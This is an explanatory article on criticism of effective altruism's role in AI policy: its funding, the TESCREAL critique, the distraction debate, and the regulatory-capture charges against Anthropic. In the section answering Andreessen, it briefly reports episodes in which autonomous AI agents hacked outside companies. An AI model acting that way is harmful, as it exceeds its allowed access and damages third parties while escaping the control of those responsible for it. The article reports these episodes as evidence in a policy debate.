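# Public criticism of effective altruism in AI governance debates

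## Effective altruism and its place in AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good, and acts on them. It began among philosophers at Oxford around 2009 as a project about charity, mainly to address poverty and disease in poor countries. Some members later came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life or leave people permanently without control of their future. Donors from the movement then paid for much of the early work on AI safety, which is research and advocacy intended to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. Because of that money and the careers it started, effective altruism keeps coming up in arguments over AI regulation, usually as an accusation.

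The label "effective altruist" is hard to apply because many people and groups are EA-linked, meaning they have documented funding, employment or membership ties to the movement, but do not call themselves effective altruists.

### Origins and method

Most effective altruists trace their thinking to a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, as Levov (2026) recounts in *Getting Good*. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy one's clothes, but that matters less than the child's life. He concluded that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant ought to do so. The rule applies regardless of distance, so people have as much duty to give money to save a child dying of malaria on another continent as to rescue the child in the pond. Many people balk at that step, as Levov did on first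 hearing the argument, when he wondered why anyone should owe money to a stranger on the other side of the world.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applied the argument to his own spending and decided in 2009 to give away a large part of his income. That November he launched Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, and fellow philosopher William MacAskill. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. Membership passed 1,000 in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015).

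Effective altruism took the old idea of a pledge to give and added an insistence on comparing charities by the good they do per dollar. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, claims that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is even roughly right, a donor's choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift.

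The comparison needs a common unit, and Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-linked funder, set out its own in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Each dollar it spends on global health and wellbeing must create as much value as $1,000 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme must therefore provide at least one year of healthy life for every $100. The funder also tries to equalise returns across its areas by moving money to whichever would achieve more with the next dollar, until the difference disappears.

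Mosquito nets are the standard example. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) describes a $62.6 million grant for more than 16 million nets to protect over 27 million people in Nigeria, or about $2.30 a person. Saving a life costs much more, because most of those people would have survived anyway. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, estimated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved more than 36,000 lives, or roughly $5,200 each. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) gives the 2021 figures and also describes a case where the evidence looks weaker. Researchers have disputed an influential 2004 study of deworming drugs, but GiveWell went on funding the treatment.

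### The step from longtermism to AI

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. It grew out of the same quantitative approach and leads readily to concern about AI. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there may be trillions of them if humanity survives. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, threatens all of those lives. Even a slight reduction in such a risk could therefore do more good than almost anything else a donor could fund.

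Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a research programme cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. The programme would save a million lives on average, far more than any bed-net campaign of similar cost. But nobody can run a trial to find out whether the true reduction was one in a million, one in a billion or nothing. A donor to a bed-net campaign can at least compare deaths in one district with deaths in another.

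AI entered this reasoning through two older bodies of work, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity and early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* listed power-seeking AI systems as a danger alongside engineered pathogens and nuclear war.

A person can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues for spending on the grounds that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years and the world is not ready for it. On that view, most of the people at risk are alive today, and even a good argument against longtermism does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

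### The main bodies

Effective altruism has no leader and no official spokesperson. It has a cluster of organisations, and four of them matter most here.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) said when it announced the new name that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. It made its first AI safety grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

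GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, researches health and poverty charities and advises donors, including Coefficient Giving, on which grants to make. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion.

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, supports hundreds of local and student groups, moderates the movement's online forum and deals with the press.

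80,000 Hours, named for the approximate number of hours in a working life, advises people on careers. It became known for "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a high-paying job and donating the proceeds. It now also publishes guidance on working in AI and keeps a job board that Coefficient Giving recommends to people who want to enter the field.

Grants and career advice have built an AI safety workforce. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the growth of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS was a student side project when it received $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains cohorts of about 100 several times a year and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at large AI companies and government institutes. Admirers see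 a small early grant that succeeded, but a critic could object that one funder is shaping who becomes an expert.

### Where the money goes

The best overall figures come from Moore (2026), *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a Giving What We Can memo. They cover more than 70 organisations, and the shares are rough estimates.

| Money moved in 2025 | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks, including AI | Animal welfare |
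|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | about $490 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All others | about $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |

In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, answers the movement's critics by saying that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. The 2025 figures support his claim for the movement as a whole, especially since "catastrophic risks" also covers pandemics. They do not support it for Coefficient Giving, which committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, about as much as it gave to global health.

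Coefficient Giving's AI spending has also grown fast. It committed $168 million to the same AI work in 2024 and was on track in September 2026 to pass $1 billion for the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had directed $260 million to AI risk in total up to 2022.

Spending on global health is also rising. Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, although Reid put the grants made by 30 November at $373.4 million. That day, Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, more than half of it for malaria. The biggest EA-linked donor now plans to spend on AI and global health at a similar scale, so descriptions of it as purely an AI lobby, or as a health charity with a minor interest in AI, are a few years out of date.

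### Who belongs

Nobody keeps a membership list for the movement, so descriptions of it rely on the *EA Survey 2024*, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. About 2,100 people answered. About 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. Respondents were 69% men and 75% white, and their average age was 32. Nearly a third of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

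Critics with different politics quote these numbers, and the 70% figure is the useful one for those on the right. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) call the movement a textbook target for Donald Trump and note that opponents have publicized some members' support for open borders. They add that a young, male, white and highly educated group is easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite.

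Criticism from the left concerns power. MIT Technology Review cited similar figures from a 2020 survey and argued that a few people with similar backgrounds had decided which causes were best, while the charities they favoured worked mostly in poor countries. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, told the magazine that a handful of funders select for ideas that match their own, knowingly or not. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism accepted part of this criticism, saying that a narrow group of people could not solve problems of this size.

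Kemp's point is the more serious of the two because it describes how a narrow membership could produce narrow conclusions. The percentages alone cannot show that this happened. They cover only the people who chose to answer, and no one can tell how typical those people are because the movement's true make-up is unknown. The percentages also do not show who holds the AI policy jobs that EA-linked money pays for.

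### The collapse of FTX

Effective altruism had a scandal about money before any of the large fights over AI. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give and became the best-known effective altruist. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund, whose priorities included artificial intelligence and which had made 262 grants and investments by June. He also financed a political committee that spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Oxford researcher running for Congress in Oregon on pandemic preparedness and economic growth. Flynn lost the Democratic primary, and some local voters thought he was a front for outside money.

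FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund disappeared with the company, but the damage to the movement's reputation lasted. Puel's *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (2026) describes effective altruism as the veil of virtue behind which Bankman-Fried hid his misconduct, and many people first heard of the movement in those terms. When its members began to appear in stories about AI companies and Washington offices, readers already associated the movement with a rich donor who talked about saving humanity and stole from his customers.

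The scandal's effect on the movement's size is harder to determine. The number of people answering the survey fell from 3,567 in *EA Survey 2022* to about 2,100 two years later, which could mean that the movement shrank or that fewer members chose to respond. Robinson says the movement is growing again after several difficult years, and points to attendance at its New York conference in October 2026.

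### The disputes in order

- November 2022: FTX collapses, and effective altruism loses its most famous donor.
- October 2023: Reporters in Washington describe how EA-linked grants pay the salaries of Horizon fellows, technology specialists whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service places in government offices and think tanks.
- November 2023: The board of OpenAI, some of whose members have EA ties, fires chief executive Sam Altman, who returns within days.
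- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill with EA-linked support that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models.
- October 2025: David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accuses the AI company Anthropic of stoking fear in order to win rules that suit it.
- September 2026: After AI company leaders call for slower development, Trump dismisses the danger as a hoax and the Defense Department posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*.

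Critics in AI governance debates repeatedly accuse effective altruism of diverting attention from the harms AI already causes, spreading fear to win control of AI, and being tied to the companies it should restrain.

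## The charge that it diverts attention from present harms

The charge that effective altruism diverts attention from present harms comes mainly from academics and writers on the left. They want researchers and governments to deal with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuses and fraud. The best known of them is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned, according to Time. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

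Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published in Wired in 2022 less than three weeks after FTX collapsed, argues that many effective altruists had decided the world's most pressing problem was to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across most tasks, from exterminating humanity. In her account, rich donors who shared that fear funded companies and institutes that promised to build a beneficial AGI. One of those companies, OpenAI, released the language model GPT-3, other firms raced to build larger ones, and the models produced hateful text and disinformation in bulk. Gebru therefore accuses the movement not only of neglecting present harms but of helping to cause them in the name of safety.

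Her evidence is mostly about money. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it from EA-linked billionaires. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was sponsoring a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum she had not seen in any academic discipline. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. But two of the products she cited as harmful came from Meta and Stability AI, and she named no link between either company and the movement, so ordinary commercial rivalry must explain part of the race.

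### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru developed the argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent years among longtermists before turning against them. They wanted to explain why so many companies had set out to build AGI at all. The same people kept turning up in several overlapping movements, Torres recalls in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and naming every movement each time made the draft unmanageable. They coined an acronym, TESCREAL, and published the paper in 2024. The letters stand for:

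- Transhumanism, the aim of radically enhancing human beings through technology.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which took shape in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that an AI able to improve itself will quickly leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
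- Rationalism, a community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism.

Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Francis Galton and his followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer, which would take many generations. Later, genetic engineering seemed to offer the same improvement within one generation, and a second wave of eugenics formed around it. Transhumanism links the two waves because it was developed by first-wave eugenicists, who asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human if they might create something superior to humans. Gebru and Torres see AGI as the latest version of that wish.

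They also argue that the old prejudices survived, pointing to the bundle's preoccupation with IQ and to leading longtermists who approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence. Torres also cites a 1980s book in which Peter Singer, whose pond argument inspired effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the "humanity" AI safety promises to save excludes Black and other marginalised people.

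The line of descent is convincing for transhumanism but much less so for effective altruism, which grew out of an essay about poverty in distant countries. Gebru partly conceded this in the Truthdig discussion. She said that the last part of the acronym need not be transhumanist, though longtermists often seem to be, and that all seven share a utilitarian urge to maximise something. The evidence of prejudice consists largely of statements by prominent people. Showing that such attitudes are widespread would require a survey of members or a study of whom the movement hires and funds. Even if the movement's origins were disreputable, that would not settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

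Gebru and Torres also make an argument in the paper that does not depend on intellectual ancestry. They argue that engineers can test a translation program because they know what it is for, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that a "safe AGI" is a contradiction and that researchers should build tools with a defined purpose instead. In her essay, Gebru cites the example of Te Hiku Media, which built language technology to revive te reo Māori under a licence that ensures the data benefits Māori first.

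### Who sets the agenda

Critics often treat three claims as one: that focusing on speculative risks takes attention and money from present harms, that a rich and unrepresentative group decides which AI problems matter, and that longtermist ethics undervalues living people. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim about who decides starts from the movement's narrow membership. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think the rich worry about extinction because no lesser AI disaster is likely to reach them. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that a decade earlier, people in the field laughed at talk of an AI apocalypse and could avoid those who believed in it. Now, she said, the believers were at the forefront of the funding, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her job.

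AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes a milder case in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risk seriously but argues that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies, especially in the current US administration. The political part of that explanation has held up poorly, since a year later the same administration was attacking effective altruism by name.

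To prove that donors set the agenda, a researcher would have to show that people changed what they studied after taking the money, or that similar people who did not take it kept working on other topics. Prizes, campus courses and career advice show only that donors offered inducements. Still, it would be odd if they had no effect, and the growth of the MATS training programme suggests a large one. There is good evidence that EA-linked donors built a field of research, but much weaker evidence that they drew people away from studying bias or labour abuses.

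### Whether living people count for less

Torres uses population figures to explain the charge against longtermist ethics. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. Compared with that possible population, the number of poor people today is tiny, and even the worst disasters in history look small. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called those disasters "mere ripples" on the great sea of life.

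Gebru applies the point to workers. She cites a Wall Street Journal report on Kenyans who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. Gebru argues that if utopia is close, his suffering becomes a blip on the way. The philosopher Alice Crary similarly argues in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) that longtermism encourages people to play down the harms and environmental damage caused by big AI companies.

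Gebru also thinks that the philosophy flatters the rich. In her view, billionaires learn from it that humanity needs their brains and money for a grander task, and never that they should not be billionaires or that they owe something to the workers they exploit. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the New Republic, makes this its main charge, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the hoarded wealth and the oligarchy they wanted for themselves. The essay appeared in October 2026, weeks after the Defense Department's slogan against effective altruism, and Gyauch-Lewis had no more sympathy for the White House than for the movement. Neither did David Futrelle (2026), whose *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, in the Nation, argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complained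 of.

The word "hoarding" doesn't fit Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. The criticism is stronger if it concerns power, because a donor who gives away a fortune still chooses where it goes, and effective altruism deals far more with how to spend money well than with whether anyone should have so much of it. The New Republic's claim about motive would need further support, such as evidence that rich effective altruists resist taxes or labour rules more than other rich people do.

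Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers the ethical charge by pointing out that effective altruism's large funders also support charities for people alive today, as the movement's spending on global health shows. Brennan adds that most people who worry about AI expect the danger within decades, so they do not need to appeal to trillions of unborn people to justify the worry. On this view the disagreement is factual, because whether someone puts AI or climate change first depends on whether they think AI may kill everyone in 30 years.

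Brennan also argues that anyone who cares about climate change already cares about future people. Torres agrees but denies that this leads to longtermism. A person can store nuclear waste carefully to protect later generations without believing in a duty to fill the universe with as many people as possible. Brennan's point about charity also misses part of Gebru's complaint, because giving malaria nets to people in Nigeria does not help content moderators in Nairobi.

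### Testing the crowding-out claim

The claim about attention and money matters most for governance, because legislators have limited time. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported critics' fear that EA-linked fellows would steer Congress away from more immediate rules on technology companies. Some of the fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*, so they were close to the drafting of bills.

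Britain's House of Lords, which is not a left-wing body, has also warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts. But the problems the Lords considered more urgent were mainly about security, such as cyber attacks and terrorist content. A focus on security could draw attention away from the labour abuses and discrimination that concern Gebru as easily as a focus on extinction could.

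Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

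Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. The P values are adjusted for the study's many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone does not explain a result.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
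|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
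| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk and did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only one result favours the critics, the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise, with a margin of error that includes a fall of about 0.2 points but not one of 0.42. However, it had no British participants, so it did not fully repeat Study 2.

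The experiments count against distraction in individual minds but, like opinion polls, leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reads the results in much the same way. Some defenders go too far by treating the experiments as settling the matter, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* does when it cites them as proof that the distraction claim is false. The participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has had years of such coverage. They could also give every risk a high score, but a Senate committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one day fewer for a hearing on face recognition, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

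Testing whether interest in existential risk has diverted legislators from present harms would require counting hearings, staff hours and bills on each subject before and after that interest grew. Even if attention to present harms fell, other events could have caused the drop. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point about critics' claim that talk of extinction drew investment into AI. ChatGPT may have drawn the investment first and prompted the talk afterwards.

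Published grant totals do not settle the question either. The rise in Coefficient Giving's AI commitments shows that safety research grew, but not that anyone cut a grant for work on discrimination. Because the funder shifts money between its own areas, a dollar it withheld from AI safety would probably have gone to work on malaria or pandemics rather than to an audit of police software. Crowding out is more plausible among other foundations, which might follow the trend, and among doctoral students, who might choose a subject for its stipends. Tracing their choices over several years would be slow, but it would test Gebru's claim far better than another survey.

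### Whether both concerns call for the same rules

Many people in the field reject the choice between present and future risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price answered a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. He asked why readers should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines such connections and argues that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society divided by disinformation may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly.

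If that is right, some rules serve both camps. Mandatory testing before release could show whether a model produces racist outputs or gives help with weapons, and legal liability would give companies a reason to prevent both.

Critics reply that the overlap is smaller than it sounds. When prominent figures called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Gebru and her colleagues published their own priorities, including the treatment of data workers, the spread of synthetic text, the use of AI against refugees at borders, and false accusations based on face recognition. A law regulating developers of the largest models, such as California's SB 1047, would do little about most of these. Police can make a wrongful arrest using a small, cheap program that no one considers a threat to humanity.

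Gebru and Torres also object to the word "safety". They argue that a company that says it is protecting humanity from AGI can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for them. Whether the overlap argument holds therefore depends on the bill. A broad testing rule can serve both groups, but a rule that covers only catastrophic risks does not address the harms on Gebru's list, and legislators may believe they have dealt with AI.

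### Whether the TESCREAL label fits

Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats the bundle as a single ideology, as if anyone who held one of the seven beliefs held all of them. Brennan writes that it is not unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres also put both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, though the two want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, and he wants research to stop indefinitely. Andreessen thinks that AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cause deaths.

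Torres answers that the two sides are schools within a single movement. Both imagine digital minds, vastly greater intelligence and the settlement of space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres calling their visions of the future "more or less identical". On people who hold only some of the beliefs, Globaia's digest of the paper notes that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies.

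Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections and free speech that would make them look alike to a medieval peasant. The label helps explain why Silicon Valley talks about AGI at all. It is a poor guide for a legislator, because a person's estimate of the probability of disaster, which Torres treats as a difference within the same group, decides whether that person lobbies for strict rules or for none.

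## The charge that it spreads fear to win control of AI

Marc Andreessen, the investor whom Gebru and Torres group with effective altruists, thinks people who warn of an AI catastrophe are either naive or seeking personal gain. He is an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in technology start-ups. Officials in Donald Trump's second administration have made a similar argument, adding that strict rules would let China win the race to build AI. In September 2026 they applied this argument to effective altruism by name.

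### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed his central idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983. According to the Independent Institute, Yandle noticed that American bans on selling alcohol had two kinds of supporters: Baptists, who believed alcohol was evil, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally and earned more when legal sellers had to close.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, finds both kinds in the campaign for AI regulation. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity: "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it." His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation left a few approved AI companies safe from start-ups and from open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. Congress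 passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger. (Banks also grow for other reasons, so their size alone does not show that the law helped them.)

Andreessen also suspects some of the apparent Baptists, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to worry. He does not name effective altruism in this passage, but one of his links leads to a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's centre at Oxford. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed another link and found a project on AI's benefits and dangers, started by researchers who already worked for Stanford. Jacobs called Andreessen's description of such people "a plain old lie".

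The comparison with Prohibition is also loose, because bootleggers profited by breaking a law that their competitors obeyed. A large AI company would have to obey an AI law, and could profit from it only if compliance cost its competitors more than they could afford.

Andreessen accepts that attacking motives is not enough, so he also disputes the warnings themselves. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asks people who believe the warnings for a testable hypothesis and complains that they mostly reply that nobody can prove a disaster won't happen.

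That was a reasonable demand in 2023, but some of the evidence he asked for has since appeared. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) mentions a series of episodes in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside companies. These episodes fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone, but they do show that a program can cause serious trouble without being alive.

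According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, Andreessen wants big companies and start-ups to develop AI without government interference, open-source AI to spread without barriers, and governments and businesses to manage the risks together. Under his plan, big companies would not get what he calls a government-protected cartel, and the West would achieve global dominance in AI. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2023), he described the alternative as an industry in which "you need to have fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people."

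His firm, a16z, later used the same argument against campaign groups, describing them as idealists and opportunists who work in parallel. It presents its own political programme as standing up for builders and innovators. But a16z invests in start-ups and gains when the rules on them are light, so if profit is a reason to distrust the people who want regulation, it is equally a reason to distrust a16z.

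### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears. 404 Media quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's worries.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's lead AI adviser, replied to him on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reported on 14 October that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

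Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by a regulated firm, or its allies, so that the rules serve the firm. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. A leading AI company warns the public that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Alarmed voters and legislators demand strict rules.
3. The rules require tests, reports and lawyers, and these cost about the same whatever a company's size.
4. The leading company can afford them. Start-ups and open-source developers cannot, so they give up or never begin.
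5. The leading company has fewer competitors and can charge more.

Sacks was still making this argument in August 2026, when Fortune (2026) described his view that Anthropic wanted regulation that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Each step in the sequence is plausible. Whether the sequence describes AI regulation depends mostly on the third and fourth steps, which legislators can change by deciding whom a law covers.

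### Who would pay

The law at issue in 2025 was California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to be more transparent and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the law's drafters had designed it to affect only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Decoder. The table shows why that threshold matters, using a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year for any company.

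| Company's yearly revenue | Share of revenue spent, law covers everyone | Share of revenue spent, law starts at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A law that covered every AI company would ruin the smallest and barely affect the largest, as Andreessen and Sacks fear. With the threshold set at $500 million in revenue, small companies pay nothing, while Anthropic and its biggest rivals pay. A company that has just passed the threshold has the most reason to complain, because it pays a larger share of its revenue than its larger competitors do.

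The behaviour of the big companies also counts against the theory. If they expected such rules to protect them from competition, they should have welcomed the rules. But Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to put pressure on the law's supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all objected to SB 1047 a year earlier.

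Anthropic's public answer to Sacks was conciliatory. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) said the company wanted to speak honestly about risks and benefits, and he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI should above all help people, for instance through medical breakthroughs. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 as a practical step because Congress had made so little progress, but that he would prefer one clear national standard. Nextgov (2025) covered his response under the headline *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash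 with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, supported the company.

Sacks could make a narrower claim. He accused only Anthropic, and a rule can favour one large company over others. A law requiring safety reports would add little to the costs of a developer that already publishes them, while a competitor that publishes none would have to change how it works. Small companies might also suffer indirectly, because many of them build on models that large developers give away, and a developer facing new duties might stop doing so. Legislators could later lower the threshold, too.

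These are reasonable worries about the design of a law, but they do not show that Anthropic warned about AI in order to get one. That would take something like a lobbying record showing that the company asked for a clause because it would burden its rivals. Even then the danger might be real, just as fire is a real danger even though companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from people's fear of it.

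### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

A month later, in a post on X, Sacks widened his criticism from one company to a whole movement. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network he said effective altruist billionaires had paid for. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his evidence to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development.

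Weiss-Blatt counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors for efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as by far the largest source and concluded that the funding had created a top-down movement with no real grassroots.

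The sum is plausible. Coefficient Giving alone committed about $780 million to AI risk through 2025, excluding 2023. Sacks called the money "propaganda money" and said it had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. But much of it went to technical research and to training researchers, which would spread fear among the public only slowly and indirectly.

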